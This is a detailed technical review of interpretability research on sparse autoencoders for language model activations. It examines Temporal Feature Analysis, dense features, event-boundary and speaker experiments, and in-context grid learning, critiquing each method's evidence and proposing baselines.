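The gain may be small because the code already includes most of the persistent signal, or because the correction, which uses one earlier token and the same weight in every text, is too simple to find the rest. In a follow-up on BatchTopK SAEs, Luo and colleagues let each past feature also add the directions of eight others. Features with similar directions helped more than features that tend to fire nearby in the text. The useful information from the past therefore seems to lie mainly along each feature's own direction, rather than in links between features such as "dough" and "oven".

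### Features that fire on many tokens

A few features in ordinary SAEs fire for long stretches. Researchers call a feature dense if it fires on more than about 10% of tokens, and some have suspected that dense features are by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed all the directions that dense features use from the layer 25 activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense features than an SAE trained after removing the directions used by an equal number of other features. Dense features therefore reflect something in the activations, though this doesn't establish what they represent.

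Dense features, which fire on a large share of tokens, can still change quickly. Sun and colleagues found dense features in the early layers that mostly fire on content words such as nouns and verbs and skip words like "the", so they can turn on and off at almost every token. High density alone wouldn't produce long runs of consecutive active tokens either. If a feature fired on half of all tokens at random, its runs would average only two tokens.

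Some dense features track position. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one in GPT-2 Small that fires more and more towards the end of a text and another that fires more near the beginning. Sun and colleagues searched for such features by correlating each feature's activation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They counted a feature as tracking position if the absolute rank correlation exceeded 0.4. Distance from the start of a text changes slowly, but it carries no information about the topic.

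They also computed their correlations from the projection onto the feature's direction rather than its strength in the code, because they suspected that the direction carries the position even when the feature is below its firing threshold. As with $R(\tau)$, a high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the position can be read from the code.

The features closest to slow-changing concepts are in the middle layers. They fire on long runs of consecutive tokens, and many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that one stops firing and the other starts when the subject changes. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features bind to whatever the current context is about, and call them context-binding.

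To test this, the researchers steered the model towards each feature in a pair while it continued a text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to passages where one feature had fired or to passages where the other had. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the verdict in the intended direction. For the eleven best pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

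The changes in verdict are more convincing evidence than the rise in unclear cases, because a continuation will usually resemble its own text more than an unrelated one, whatever the steering does. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs might also represent general properties that are hard to name, such as background versus current events. They also say they can explain less than half of the dense features.

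If the binding interpretation is right, these features show that a standard SAE can follow a slow change within a text. They would still fail the stricter sense of recovery, in which one feature stands for one concept, because an active feature would tell a reader that a stretch of text belongs together but not what it is about.

### A persistent signal in an intermittent code

The findings of Ma and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues can both be true of the same feature. Suppose that the baking direction has a projection of 10 at "dough" and 4 at each of the next 20 tokens, against a usual level of 2. If the feature needs a projection of 6 to fire, it fires once, at "dough". All of its activation then falls on one word, yet $R(\tau)$ is 0.25 throughout the next 20 tokens. (This is a simplification, since an SAE's encoder may use a somewhat different direction from its decoder.)

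*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes two position features in GPT-2 Small that seem to be cut off at low values, and suggests that the TopK limit is the cause. Because the limit may remove weak activations, a persistent direction is not enough to show that the code exposes a concept. A baking feature, for example, would have to fire on most tokens of a passage about baking, including words like "and" and "she", and only rarely elsewhere.

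Luo and colleagues also joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token from the BatchTopK code of Gemma-2-2B. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a token from a given subject above a token from another, so guessing scores 0.5. With all features available, the AUC was 0.79. They then replaced each code with a running average over recent tokens, in which a token's weight falls by 10% with each step back. With the same encoder, the AUC rose to 0.91.

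The code of a single token thus contains a good deal of information about the subject, but less than the codes of recent tokens combined. Averaging recent codes would help even if no feature stayed on for as long as the subject lasted. Features that only detected words such as "velocity" or "enzyme" would be enough, since a stretch of recent text contains more of those words than any one token.

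## How Temporal Feature Analysis splits an activation

A running average over recent codes weights each token only by how far back it is. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), the method of Lubana and colleagues, learns which earlier tokens to average and chooses them afresh at each position. It then subtracts this average from the current activation and describes the remainder with a sparse code. (The ICLR 2026 version of their paper calls the method "Temporal SAE", a name that also belongs to a different method by Bhalla and colleagues.)

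Temporal Feature Analysis is based on an idea from computational neuroscience, where researchers who model sound or video often assume that recent history accounts for part of the current signal and that the rest is new. Lubana and colleagues apply this to language models by writing each activation as $x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$, where $x_{p,t}$ is the predictable part and $x_{n,t}$ is the novel part.

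### From the context to the remainder

TFA uses a single dictionary $D$ to encode and decode both parts. For each token $t$ it takes five steps:

1. It computes a dense code $v_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x_i)$ for the current token and every earlier one. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and nothing limits how many features are active.
2. An attention layer compares the current token's code, which serves as the query, with the earlier codes. It gives each earlier token a positive weight, and the weights add up to one.
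3. The layer passes the earlier codes through a learned linear map and averages them with these weights. TFA rescales the average so that its reconstruction fits $x_t$ as closely as possible. This is the predictive code $z_{p,t}$.
4. TFA subtracts the reconstruction $D z_{p,t}$ from $x_t$.
5. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder turns the remainder into the novel code $z_{n,t}$.

In symbols, with one attention head,

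$$z_{p,t} = s_t \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{t,i}\, W v_i, \qquad z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ are the weights, $W$ is the learned map, $s_t$ is the rescaling factor and $\sigma$ keeps the strongest features. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z_{n,t})\Big]$$

The sparsity penalty $S$, or the TopK limit that replaces it, applies only to the novel code.

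For example, suppose the two earlier activations are (4, 1) and (4, −1) and the current one is (4, 3). Let the dictionary contain A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, −1). Let $W$ leave the codes unchanged, and let attention weight both earlier tokens equally.

- The earlier tokens have dense codes (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1), in the order A, B, C.
- The average, (4, 0.5, 0.5), is the predictive code. B and C cancel out, so the predictive part is (4, 0). This is already the best fit, so $s_t = 1$.
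- Subtraction leaves the novel part, (0, 3).
- The novel code needs only B, with strength 3.

The full code is (4, 3.5, 0.5), which reconstructs (4, 3) exactly. If the first coordinate stands for the topic and the second for the current word, TFA has separated the two.

### The current token helps to choose its own context

The example assumed equal weights. But the query comes from the current activation, (4, 3), so an attention layer that weighted earlier activations by their similarity to it would give more weight to (4, 1), whose dot product with (4, 3) is 19, than to (4, −1), whose dot product is 13. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average would be (4, 0.8) before rescaling. Some of the upward component would then count as predictable, even though the two earlier activations pointed up and down equally.

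The rescaling also depends on the current activation. If that activation were (2, 3) and the weights stayed equal, TFA would halve the average to (2, 0).

The predictive code depends on the current token as well as the past, because the query comes from the current token. It describes how well an average of earlier activations can match the current one, which is a reasonable way to look for context inside an activation. But the code may reflect a property of the text that the context had not determined before the current token arrived. Taking the query from the previous token instead could test this.

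An average over many earlier tokens tends to change slowly, whatever the features mean. Some of the smoothness in predictive codes therefore comes from the architecture, which affects how much weight to give the later results on stories, conversations and graph walks.

### Reconstruction

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from the Pile, taken from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, counting from zero. One passage in the paper also gives layer 15 for Gemma, which looks like a mistake because the training details, dictionary analysis and online demonstration all give layer 12. They trained every SAE from scratch because published ones gave results that varied widely by source. This variation is a reason to be cautious about any claim that standard SAEs in general lack some structure.

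The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. "Attention only" is a version of TFA without the novel code.

| Measure | Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Attention only | TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error | Stories | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.34 | 0.139 |
| Normalised error | Web | 0.19 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.36 | 0.139 |
| Normalised error | Code | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.38 | 0.152 |
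| FVE | Stories | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| FVE | Web | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| FVE | Code | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

TFA has a slightly lower error than BatchTopK on stories, the same error on web text and a slightly higher one on code. Lubana and colleagues present this as a sanity check, and it rules out the possibility that TFA finds temporal structure only by ignoring much of the activation. It doesn't show that TFA describes activations more compactly, because TFA adds a dense code that the SAEs don't have.

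### Most of the length, little of the variance

The predictive part accounts for 74% to 81% of the combined length of the two parts, depending on the kind of text. But by itself it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains 64% to 66%. This is possible because a steady component adds length but no variance.

The predictive part can account for most of the combined length of the two parts but explain little of the variance. For example, the activations (11, 3), (11, −3), (9, 3) and (9, −3) could have predictive parts (11, 0), (11, 0), (9, 0) and (9, 0), and novel parts (0, 3), (0, −3), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The predictive parts have an average length of 10 and the novel parts 3, so the predictive share of the combined average length is 10/13, or 77%. But the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 9, so the predictive part explains 10%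 of the variance and the novel part 90%.

Some of the predictive part's length may come from the average activation, which is the same for every text. On web text, TFA's normalised error is 0.139 and its unexplained variance is 0.21. If the errors average out to zero, their ratio implies that variance makes up about two thirds of the squared length of the activations and the average activation makes up the rest. On stories, the average activation makes up nearly half. A predictive part that mostly reproduced this average would be long but would carry no information about topic or event.

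TFA's predictive component accounts for 11% to 17% of the variance, whereas Lubana and colleagues found earlier that 500 preceding activations can account for up to 80%. The gap is unsurprising, since TFA has to use a learned weighting of earlier tokens, while the earlier measurement used whatever combination fitted best. Lubana and colleagues instead compare the earlier finding with TFA's predictive share of about 80%, which is not a share of variance.

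The attention-only version explains 29% to 40% of the variance, well above the 11% to 17% that the predictive part explains when it is trained together with a novel code. So the novel code probably contains some information that could have been predicted from the context.

The two parts overlap little in the variation they account for, since their shares of variance add up to only two to four percentage points more than the full code explains. The parts are also almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.02, which Lubana and colleagues take to suggest that they capture separate information. This is weaker evidence, because when TFA subtracts the best-fitting multiple of a direction, the remainder is automatically perpendicular to that direction.

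Lubana and colleagues report a normalised error of about 0.5 for the predictive part alone and about 4 for the novel part alone. These figures are hard to interpret because returning zero every time would normally give an error of 1, and if two perpendicular parts nearly add up to the activation, neither alone should have a much larger error than that. Lubana and colleagues may have normalised these errors differently, or a few extreme tokens may dominate the average.

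### Thousands of active features

The predictive code is hard to read because many of its features are active. In the small example, it had three active features although the predictive part pointed along only one dictionary direction. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo and colleagues trained TFA with 16,384 features and a limit of 20 active features in the novel code. The full code had about 2,660 active features per token on Pythia-160M and about 3,680 on Gemma-2-2B.

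Lubana and colleagues answer that the predictive code is sparse in another sense, because it has low rank. The rank of a set of codes is the number of independent directions they span. The codes (4, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.25, 0.25) each have three active features, but they lie on one line, so the pair has rank one. On stories, web text and code, the predictive codes had an effective rank of about 20 to 30, compared with about 390 to 410 for the novel codes.

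A low rank makes the predictive code easier to compress, but not necessarily easier to interpret. A person would still need to know what the 20 to 30 directions mean, and the rank doesn't determine which axes to use. Averages over largely the same earlier tokens would resemble one another anyway. Researchers can compare whole code vectors or train a probe on them, but they can't easily point to one feature that represents the topic.

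The novel code works like an ordinary SAE code. Lubana and colleagues illustrate it with features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, but they give no average score for how well descriptions predict the features.

The two codes share a dictionary but came to use mostly different parts of it, although the loss does not require this. In the TFA trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the predictive code used about 2,000 entries, and about 8,000 were used mainly by the novel code. In preliminary experiments, splitting the dictionary in advance gave similar ranks and a slightly lower loss. Context and new information thus seem to use largely separate directions, at least as TFA describes them.

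### Competition during training

The loss depends on the sum of the two reconstructions, so it doesn't determine how the activation is split between the predictive and novel codes. In the small example, an empty predictive code and a novel code with A = 4 and B = 3 would also reconstruct (4, 3) exactly, but would need two sparse features instead of one. The incentive to use the context therefore comes from the limit on active features, and it should be weaker when the limit is higher.

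Lubana and colleagues saw this competition in their training curves. The novel part dominated at first because it is an ordinary SAE and learns to reconstruct quickly. As the dictionary improved, the attention layer began to produce useful averages, and training went through a chaotic phase. In successful runs, the predictive part then became dominant, and the novel part's own error became very high.

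In other runs the novel part suddenly took over again, leaving the predictive part useless. This happened rarely on Gemma but often on Llama, where replacing TopK with BatchTopK for the novel code made training stable. The researchers suggest a loss with two separate terms, one that trains the predictive code to reconstruct the activation by itself and one that trains the novel code to reconstruct only the remainder. This would remove the competition between the two codes, but they leave it to future work. Training on Llama had not finished, so they describe those results as an impression of whether the trends carry over.

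At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictive part didn't come to dominate. Lubana and colleagues think this is because late layers have to produce the next token and may discard context that would interfere. They argue that standard SAEs could therefore have the right assumptions there. This is plausible, but the training curves show the novel part eventually taking over, much as it did in the failed runs at the middle layer, so the cause could instead be a training failure. Training with the two-term loss at both depths would help distinguish the two explanations.

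### Cost and an outside comparison

Luo and colleagues, who propose a rival method, criticise TFA for its size and reconstruction. Its attention layer works on codes rather than activations, so its matrices grow with the dictionary. Four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, would hold 1.07 billion parameters, which matches the count Luo and colleagues give. Their own method adds only one parameter per feature.

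They trained all methods on about 500 million tokens from the Pile, with 16,384 features and a budget of 20 active features per token. For TFA, the budget covered only the novel code. They reported TFA separately from their main evaluation because its dense code makes the usual SAE measures hard to compare.

| Model and layer | Method | Parameters | FVE | FVE from the 20 largest entries | Description score |
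|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | BatchTopK | 25 million | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | TFA | 1,086 million | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 76 million | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | TFA | 1,112 million | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The description score is based on automated descriptions and, for TFA, covers only the novel code. On Gemma-2-2B, TFA explained 11 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK, whereas Lubana and colleagues had found that the two explained equal variance on web text.

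Differences in training may explain part of this. Lubana and colleagues used twice as many tokens as Luo and colleagues and a learning rate about three times as high. Since the predictive part dominates only late in training, a shorter and slower run could stop before TFA has converged. Luo and colleagues also used TopK for the novel code and BatchTopK for the other methods. TopK often failed on Llama, though seldom on Gemma. Their result therefore shows that TFA did worse when trained on the same number of tokens, but not that it would do worse after enough training.

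The criticism of size is sound for the version Lubana and colleagues trained, but TFA may not need such large matrices. They report that narrowing the attention layer gave similar reconstruction. With an inner width of 512, for example, the four matrices would hold about 34 million numbers instead of 1.07 billion.

Reading only the 20 largest entries is a severe test for a dense code. In the small example, dropping the smallest entry from the code (4, 3.5, 0.5) changes the reconstruction from (4, 3) to (4, 3.5), because C no longer cancels part of B. On Gemma-2-2B, even the 320 largest entries gave an FVE of 0.37. Anyone who inspects TFA's strongest features one by one will therefore miss much of what the code represents.

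## Event boundaries, speaker changes and relations learned within a text

TFA's predictive code has thousands of active features, so Lubana and colleagues compare whole codes rather than examining features one at a time. They reason that two tokens in the same event should have similar codes. They make this comparison on short stories, conversations with a chatbot and artificial texts whose word order traces a path through a grid. In all three, the predictive code is smoother and better organised than the codes of standard SAEs, though some of that smoothness comes from averaging over earlier tokens.

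### Stories with marked events

Some of the tests used texts of up to 100 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. To get stories with known event boundaries, the researchers showed GPT-5 three examples and had it write 50 more with similarly sudden changes, most of them under 150 tokens. GPT-5 also labelled the events, and the researchers checked that the labels fitted their own reading of the stories.

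In one example, Alice and her friend Maya look at the night sky and wish they could count the stars. Maya opens her laptop and starts typing, and the rest of the text is a Python program that averages star counts.

For each story, Lubana and colleagues computed a code for every token, subtracted the average code and took the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens. They plotted the results as a map with one row and one column per token. If codes stay similar throughout an event and change at its end, the map has a bright square along its diagonal for each event.

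The predictive code's similarity map showed smaller squares inside larger ones, which seemed to match the events and their parts. The maps for TopK and BatchTopK showed only weak similarities between nearby tokens, while the ReLU map showed high similarity almost everywhere. On average, predictive codes were much more similar for two tokens in the same event than for two in different events. The novel code and the standard codes generally had low similarity between tokens.

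### Tokens in the same event are also closer together

Distance confounds the comparison of averages. In a story of 120 tokens with three events of 40 tokens each, two tokens from the same event are about 14 tokens apart on average, and two from different events are about 53 apart. If a code contained no information about events, and the similarity between two tokens halved with every 20 tokens of distance, pairs within an event would still have an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.22 for pairs across events.

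Lubana and colleagues average over all pairs without matching them for distance. A fairer test would be to take pairs a fixed distance apart, say 10 tokens, and check whether they are less similar when a boundary falls between them.

The maps are better evidence than the averages because a code that only drifted would produce a band along the diagonal that fades evenly on both sides, not a square with corners. A running average with fixed weights would also blur each boundary. If the weights fall by 10% with each step back, then seven tokens into a new event, the old event still supplies about half of the average. TFA's attention layer can switch faster because it computes new weights at every token, and Lubana and colleagues report that these weights form blocks related to parts of events.

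The synthetic stories make event changes easy to detect, though. When a story turns from prose to Python, the vocabulary, punctuation and layout all change at once, so an attention layer that merely favoured tokens of a similar kind would also attend within the event. A change like the one at "At noon" in the bakery passage would be harder to detect, because a new event begins while the setting and style stay the same.

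### One feature can mark an event in a code that keeps changing

Low similarity between standard SAE codes within an event is weak evidence that standard SAEs miss events. Suppose that every token has 20 active features of equal strength, and that one stays on throughout an event while the other 19 change at each token. Before any centring, two tokens from the same event have a cosine similarity of 1/20, or 0.05, and two from different events have a similarity of 0. The map would barely show the event, even though one feature marks it perfectly. If that feature were three times as strong as the others, the similarity within the event would rise to 0.32, but the feature would be no easier to interpret.

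To find out whether such features exist, researchers would have to search the dictionary for ones that stay on during one event and off during the others. Lubana and colleagues don't report such a search for any of the codes. In the story about counting stars, a standard SAE might well have a feature for Python code that turns on at the boundary and stays on.

The same search would be worth running on the predictive code. Its map can show that one stretch of a story differs from the next, but not what either stretch is about. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that TFA recovers events, or that standard SAEs fail to, in the stricter sense of recovery where one feature stands for one concept.

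### Clustering and noise

The researchers also grouped the tokens of each story with hierarchical clustering. This algorithm starts with each token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters to build a tree. It is given no information about the order of the tokens.

In one TinyStories text, a baby finds a case of jewels in a shop and wraps it with a bow. The standard codes tended to group tokens by word, putting together occurrences of "and" from different parts of the story. The predictive codes grouped consecutive tokens into stretches that seemed to match events. Lubana and colleagues found the same contrast on a piece of computer code.

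The current word therefore strongly influences a standard code as a whole, and clustering such codes will mostly recover vocabulary. The predictive code's good result is harder to interpret. In any sufficiently smooth code, neighboring tokens are the most similar, so clustering will produce consecutive stretches whether or not the code contains information about events. The placement of the boundaries between stretches is more informative, but the researchers judged it by eye.

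In another test, the researchers added random noise to the activations before computing the codes. As the noise increased, the squares in the predictive map merged into larger ones, while the maps for the standard SAEs lost nearly all similarity between different tokens. The researchers also measured how much of the variance in the noise-free activations each method still explained. This share fell more slowly for TFA than for the standard SAEs, where it eventually dropped to about zero.

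Averaging across tokens should help with this noise. The researchers scale activations to an average length of about one and test noise levels that include 0.02. If 0.02 is the standard deviation in each of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about 0.96, nearly as long as the activation itself. Averaging 25 tokens with independent noise would reduce this to about 0.19. Standard SAEs encode each token separately, so they don't get this reduction. The test is good evidence that TFA tolerates noise, but a plain average of activations would also tolerate it.

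Lubana and colleagues think the merging squares reflect events at several scales. That's possible, but noise also makes tokens harder to tell apart, so the attention layer may spread its weights over more of them. Averaging over more tokens would make the squares larger even in a text without nested events.

### Boundaries marked by people

The idea of event boundaries comes from psychology. Lubana and colleagues cite *Event Perception* (Zacks and colleagues, 2007), a review of research on how people perceive events, and *Discovering Event Structure in Continuous Narrative Perception and Memory* (Baldassano and colleagues, 2017), a study of how people follow and remember stories. Researchers in this field often have people watch a film or read a story and mark where one event ends and another begins.

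People don't always agree on event boundaries, and they can divide a story coarsely or finely. Their disagreement shows how closely any method could be expected to match human judgments. In the TFA experiment, GPT-5 wrote the stories, under instructions to include sudden changes, and then labeled them. The results therefore show that predictive codes follow boundaries that a language model made obvious.

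A test on ordinary stories would need a second baseline that marks a boundary at every full stop, since new events usually begin at the start of a sentence. In the bakery passage, this baseline would find the boundary at "At noon" but would also mark one before "While the dough rose", where the preparations continue. A code that follows events should change more at "At noon" than at "While the dough rose".

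### Slow and fast frequencies

The kernel similarity scores are the most direct comparison of the codes with slow and fast changes in the activations. Lubana and colleagues treated each story's activations as a signal over its tokens and used a Fourier transform to write it as a sum of waves with different frequencies. They called the low-frequency waves the slow part and the rest the fast part, and set the cut-off so that each part held about half of the signal's energy.

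The appendix sets the cut-off at 0.1 times the Nyquist rate. If this refers to the highest frequency that a signal with one value per token can contain, one cycle every two tokens, the slow part consists of waves with a period of 20 tokens or more. A 20-token wave is above its average for 10 tokens and below it for 10, so "slow" can describe something that lasts only for a clause or a sentence.

The researchers then made a similarity map of all token pairs, or kernel, for each part of the signal and for each code. They compared the maps with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $K$ and $L$ are two maps, and the tilde means that the row and column averages have been removed, then

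$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{L}_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two centred maps. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

In a four-token example, the words are "the", "and", "the" and "and", where the first two come from a passage about baking and the last two from one about travel. A slow map gives 1 to pairs with the same topic and 0 to the others, while a fast map gives 1 to pairs with the same word and 0 to the others. The CKA of these two maps is 0. If a code represents topic and word equally, its map is the sum of the two and has a CKA of 0.71 with each. A high score with one map therefore doesn't rule out a high score with the other.

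| Code | CKA with the slow part | CKA with the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| TFA, novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| TFA, predictive code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Standard codes resemble the fast part more than the slow part, but their score of 0.35 for the slow part is well above zero and nearly twice the novel code's. Standard SAEs therefore seem to mix slow and fast structure, while TFA puts most of the slow structure in the predictive code and most of the fast structure in the novel code. In the preprint, Lubana and colleagues conclude from these scores that standard SAEs are similar "only" to the fast part. In the ICLR 2026 version, they write "primarily", which fits the scores better.

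They also compare the maps' spectra, meaning the sizes of the independent patterns in each map. The predictive code's spectrum is close to the slow part's, while the standard SAEs' spectra resemble the fast part's. The comparison adds little to the CKA scores, because two maps can have identical spectra and still pair up different tokens. In the four-token example, the slow and fast maps have the same spectrum but a CKA of 0.

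The average activation may also have affected how the researchers divided the signal. On stories, it makes up nearly half of the squared length of the activations, and because it is constant, its frequency is zero. Unless they removed it first, the slow half could consist largely of this average, with little that changes between events. CKA removes much of a constant's effect on the comparison, but not its effect on the choice of cut-off.

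### What averaging alone would produce

A running average removes fast changes, so when the predictive code scores 0.75 with the slow part, the comparison is partly between two smoothed versions of the same activations. The slow part would itself score 1 if it were treated as a code, even though it has no dictionary and explains nothing to a reader.

Two baselines would show how much TFA adds. The map of the raw activations would indicate whether standard SAEs lose slow structure or only reproduce the balance already in those activations. A running average of standard SAE codes would show how much simple smoothing achieves without a learned attention layer. The table of kernel scores includes neither baseline, and the comparison of pairs within and across events omits the running average.

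The second baseline could do well, because in Luo and colleagues' exam-question experiment a running average of BatchTopK codes identified the subject better than single codes did. A similar average might also produce a high score with the slow part and a large gap between pairs within an event and pairs across events.

Lubana and colleagues' closest equivalent to such a baseline is TFA without the novel code, which also represents each token by a weighted average of earlier ones. Its maps contain blocks and its clusters partly match events, but its paths through a story wind much more than the full method's. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee a very smooth code when the weights can change at every token.

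Training may explain the difference. Without a novel code, the attention layer has to reconstruct the current word as well as its context, which favours weights that change from token to token. If a novel code handles the current word, the layer can specialise in information that persists across tokens. This would be an advantage of splitting the activation, but the comparison with a fixed average would still be needed to measure its size.

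### Paths through a projection

Each code has thousands of entries, so Lubana and colleagues used UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) to plot the codes of a story's tokens in two or three dimensions. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points so that linked ones are close together. The researchers then followed the path from the story's first token to its last.

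UMAP mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so the sizes of clusters and the distances between them can be misleading. The plot can also change with the number of neighbours and other settings. If a code is smooth, a token's nearest neighbours are the tokens just before and after it, and UMAP will tend to draw a thread. When the current word dominates the code, the nearest neighbours of one "and" are the other occurrences of "and", so the path will jump back and forth. A moderate difference between two codes can therefore look dramatic.

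The researchers summarise the paths by their tortuosity, which describes how much a curve winds. A common definition divides the length of the path by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a straight line scores 1. In the ICLR 2026 version, Lubana and colleagues give these values for the story about the case of jewels:

| Raw activations | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Novel code | Predictive code |
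|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.9 | 108.6 | 86.9 | 1,069 | 98.2 | 2.8 |

The path of the raw activations is very crooked, and the TopK path is only 13% more crooked. Most of the winding in the TopK codes was therefore already present in the activations, and a faithful description of them would wind as well. The predictive code's path is much straighter because the code leaves out what changes from word to word.

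The BatchTopK value also suggests that the measure is unstable. BatchTopK and TopK are similar methods with similar reconstruction errors, yet their scores differ by a factor of 12. If tortuosity is defined as above, this can happen when a path ends near its starting point. A path of length 100 scores 10 if its ends are 10 apart, but 100 if they are 1 apart. A single story isn't enough to average out this effect.

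Lubana and colleagues connect the straight paths to "temporal straightening", which other researchers have reported in brain recordings and in language models. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) is about straightening in language models and includes a comparison of natural and random text. That comparison would be a suitable control for TFA. If the predictive path through a story with shuffled words were just as straight, the straightness would come from averaging rather than from the narrative.

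### Who is speaking

In a conversation with a chatbot, who is speaking stays the same for a whole turn, so it is a slow-changing concept with a clear label. Lubana and colleagues collected activations from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. TFA and the SAEs had been trained only on the original model, so the experiment also tested whether they worked on the instruction-tuned version.

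The researchers fitted a two-dimensional UMAP to each kind of code and to the raw activations, then plotted 100 conversations at a time. In the plot of the predictive code, the user's and the assistant's tokens occupied separate, adjoining regions and were also arranged from early to late. The plots for the standard SAEs and the novel code were more diffuse. The predictive code's path had a tortuosity of about 2.0, compared with 25 to 30 for the others.

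This order appeared without labels and on a model that TFA had not been trained on, which is encouraging. But most of the conversations contained only one exchange within the first 350 tokens, so the user's tokens came first and the assistant's came later. If a user writes 50 tokens and the assistant fills the remaining 300, a code that contained only position would separate the speakers perfectly within that conversation.

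User messages vary in length, which weakens this link between speaker and position across conversations. Researchers could therefore compare user and assistant tokens at the same position, such as token 100, or they could use conversations with many short turns. Lubana and colleagues present the two patterns as separate axes of the plot but don't report such a test.

Standard codes may contain the speaker's identity even though their plots are diffuse, because UMAP can fail to display information that a classifier would find. The paper reports that only the predictive code separated both speaker and position cleanly. The raw activations therefore didn't, even though they must contain the information, since TFA computes the predictive code from them. A probe trained on each code to identify the speaker would show whether the identity can be decoded, and a probe restricted to one feature would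 show whether the identity has its own feature.

### Relations learned from a random walk

The story and conversation experiments rely on content that the language model was trained on. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee, Lubana and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the text itself defines the relations between words. They assigned unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the nodes of a graph, which could be a grid or a ring, for example. For the grids, they took a random walk, moving from each node to one of its neighbours, and wrote down the word at every step.

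Lubana and colleagues used walks of 500 tokens on a three-by-three grid of words. If "math" is in the middle of the grid and its neighbors are "car", "sand", "bird" and "lamp", the word after "math" is always one of these four. The model has no information about the grid at the start of the text, but with enough context it learns to predict words that fit it.

The grid also appears in the activations. When the researchers projected them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, neighbouring words landed near each other in an arrangement that resembled the grid. The researchers plotted the two consecutive components, out of three examined, that best reflected the grid, which makes a grid-like plot somewhat easier to obtain. When they repeated the projection with the codes, the predictive code reproduced the grid clearly, while the standard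 SAEs and the novel code reproduced it only in part.

Researchers disagree about what the model has learned in this task. According to Kowalyshyn's *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Park and colleagues found that the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B improved sharply once the context was long enough, and took this as evidence that the model infers the structure of the whole graph. In a 2026 blog post, Andy Arditi instead attributed the improvement to induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current word and raise the probability of the words that followed them. Such heads can learn that "sand" may follow "math" without any map of the grid.

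Smoothing is a particularly serious objection in this experiment because averaging can create the grid. If five words, A to E, are arranged in a line and each has a direction perpendicular to all the others, their vectors contain no information about the order. After a walk passes from A to B, the average of the last two words is (A + B)/2. After it passes from B to C, the average is (B + C)/2. These averages have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share B, while (A + B)/2 and (D + E)/2 have a similarity of 0. A projection of such averages would therefore tend to put the words in the right order, even if the model had contributed no information about that order.

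The same would happen on a grid, since the words visited just before a node are usually close to it. The predictive code is a weighted average of earlier tokens, so a clear grid in its projection doesn't show that TFA found a map in the model. A running average of vectors that only identify the words would again be a useful baseline.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) avoids mixing neighbouring words in this way by averaging all activations of the same word within a 50-token window, which gives each word a separate vector. Any grid among these vectors must therefore come from the activations. But a grid still wouldn't prove that the model has a map, because each activation might contain a trace of the previous word. The average for "math" would then include traces of "car", "sand", "bird" and "lamp", which would bring it closer to the averages for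 words that share those neighbours.

The same paper tests whether models can use what they have learned both immediately and several tokens later, and its main conclusion is in its title. A structure visible in a projection may therefore have little influence on what the model does later.

### Moving the model to another node

Lubana and colleagues edited the predictive code to test its causal role. In walks of different lengths, they replaced the final token's position in the PCA projection with that of a target word. If the code was causal, moving the final token from "apple" to "math" should have made the model predict "car", "sand", "bird" or "lamp".

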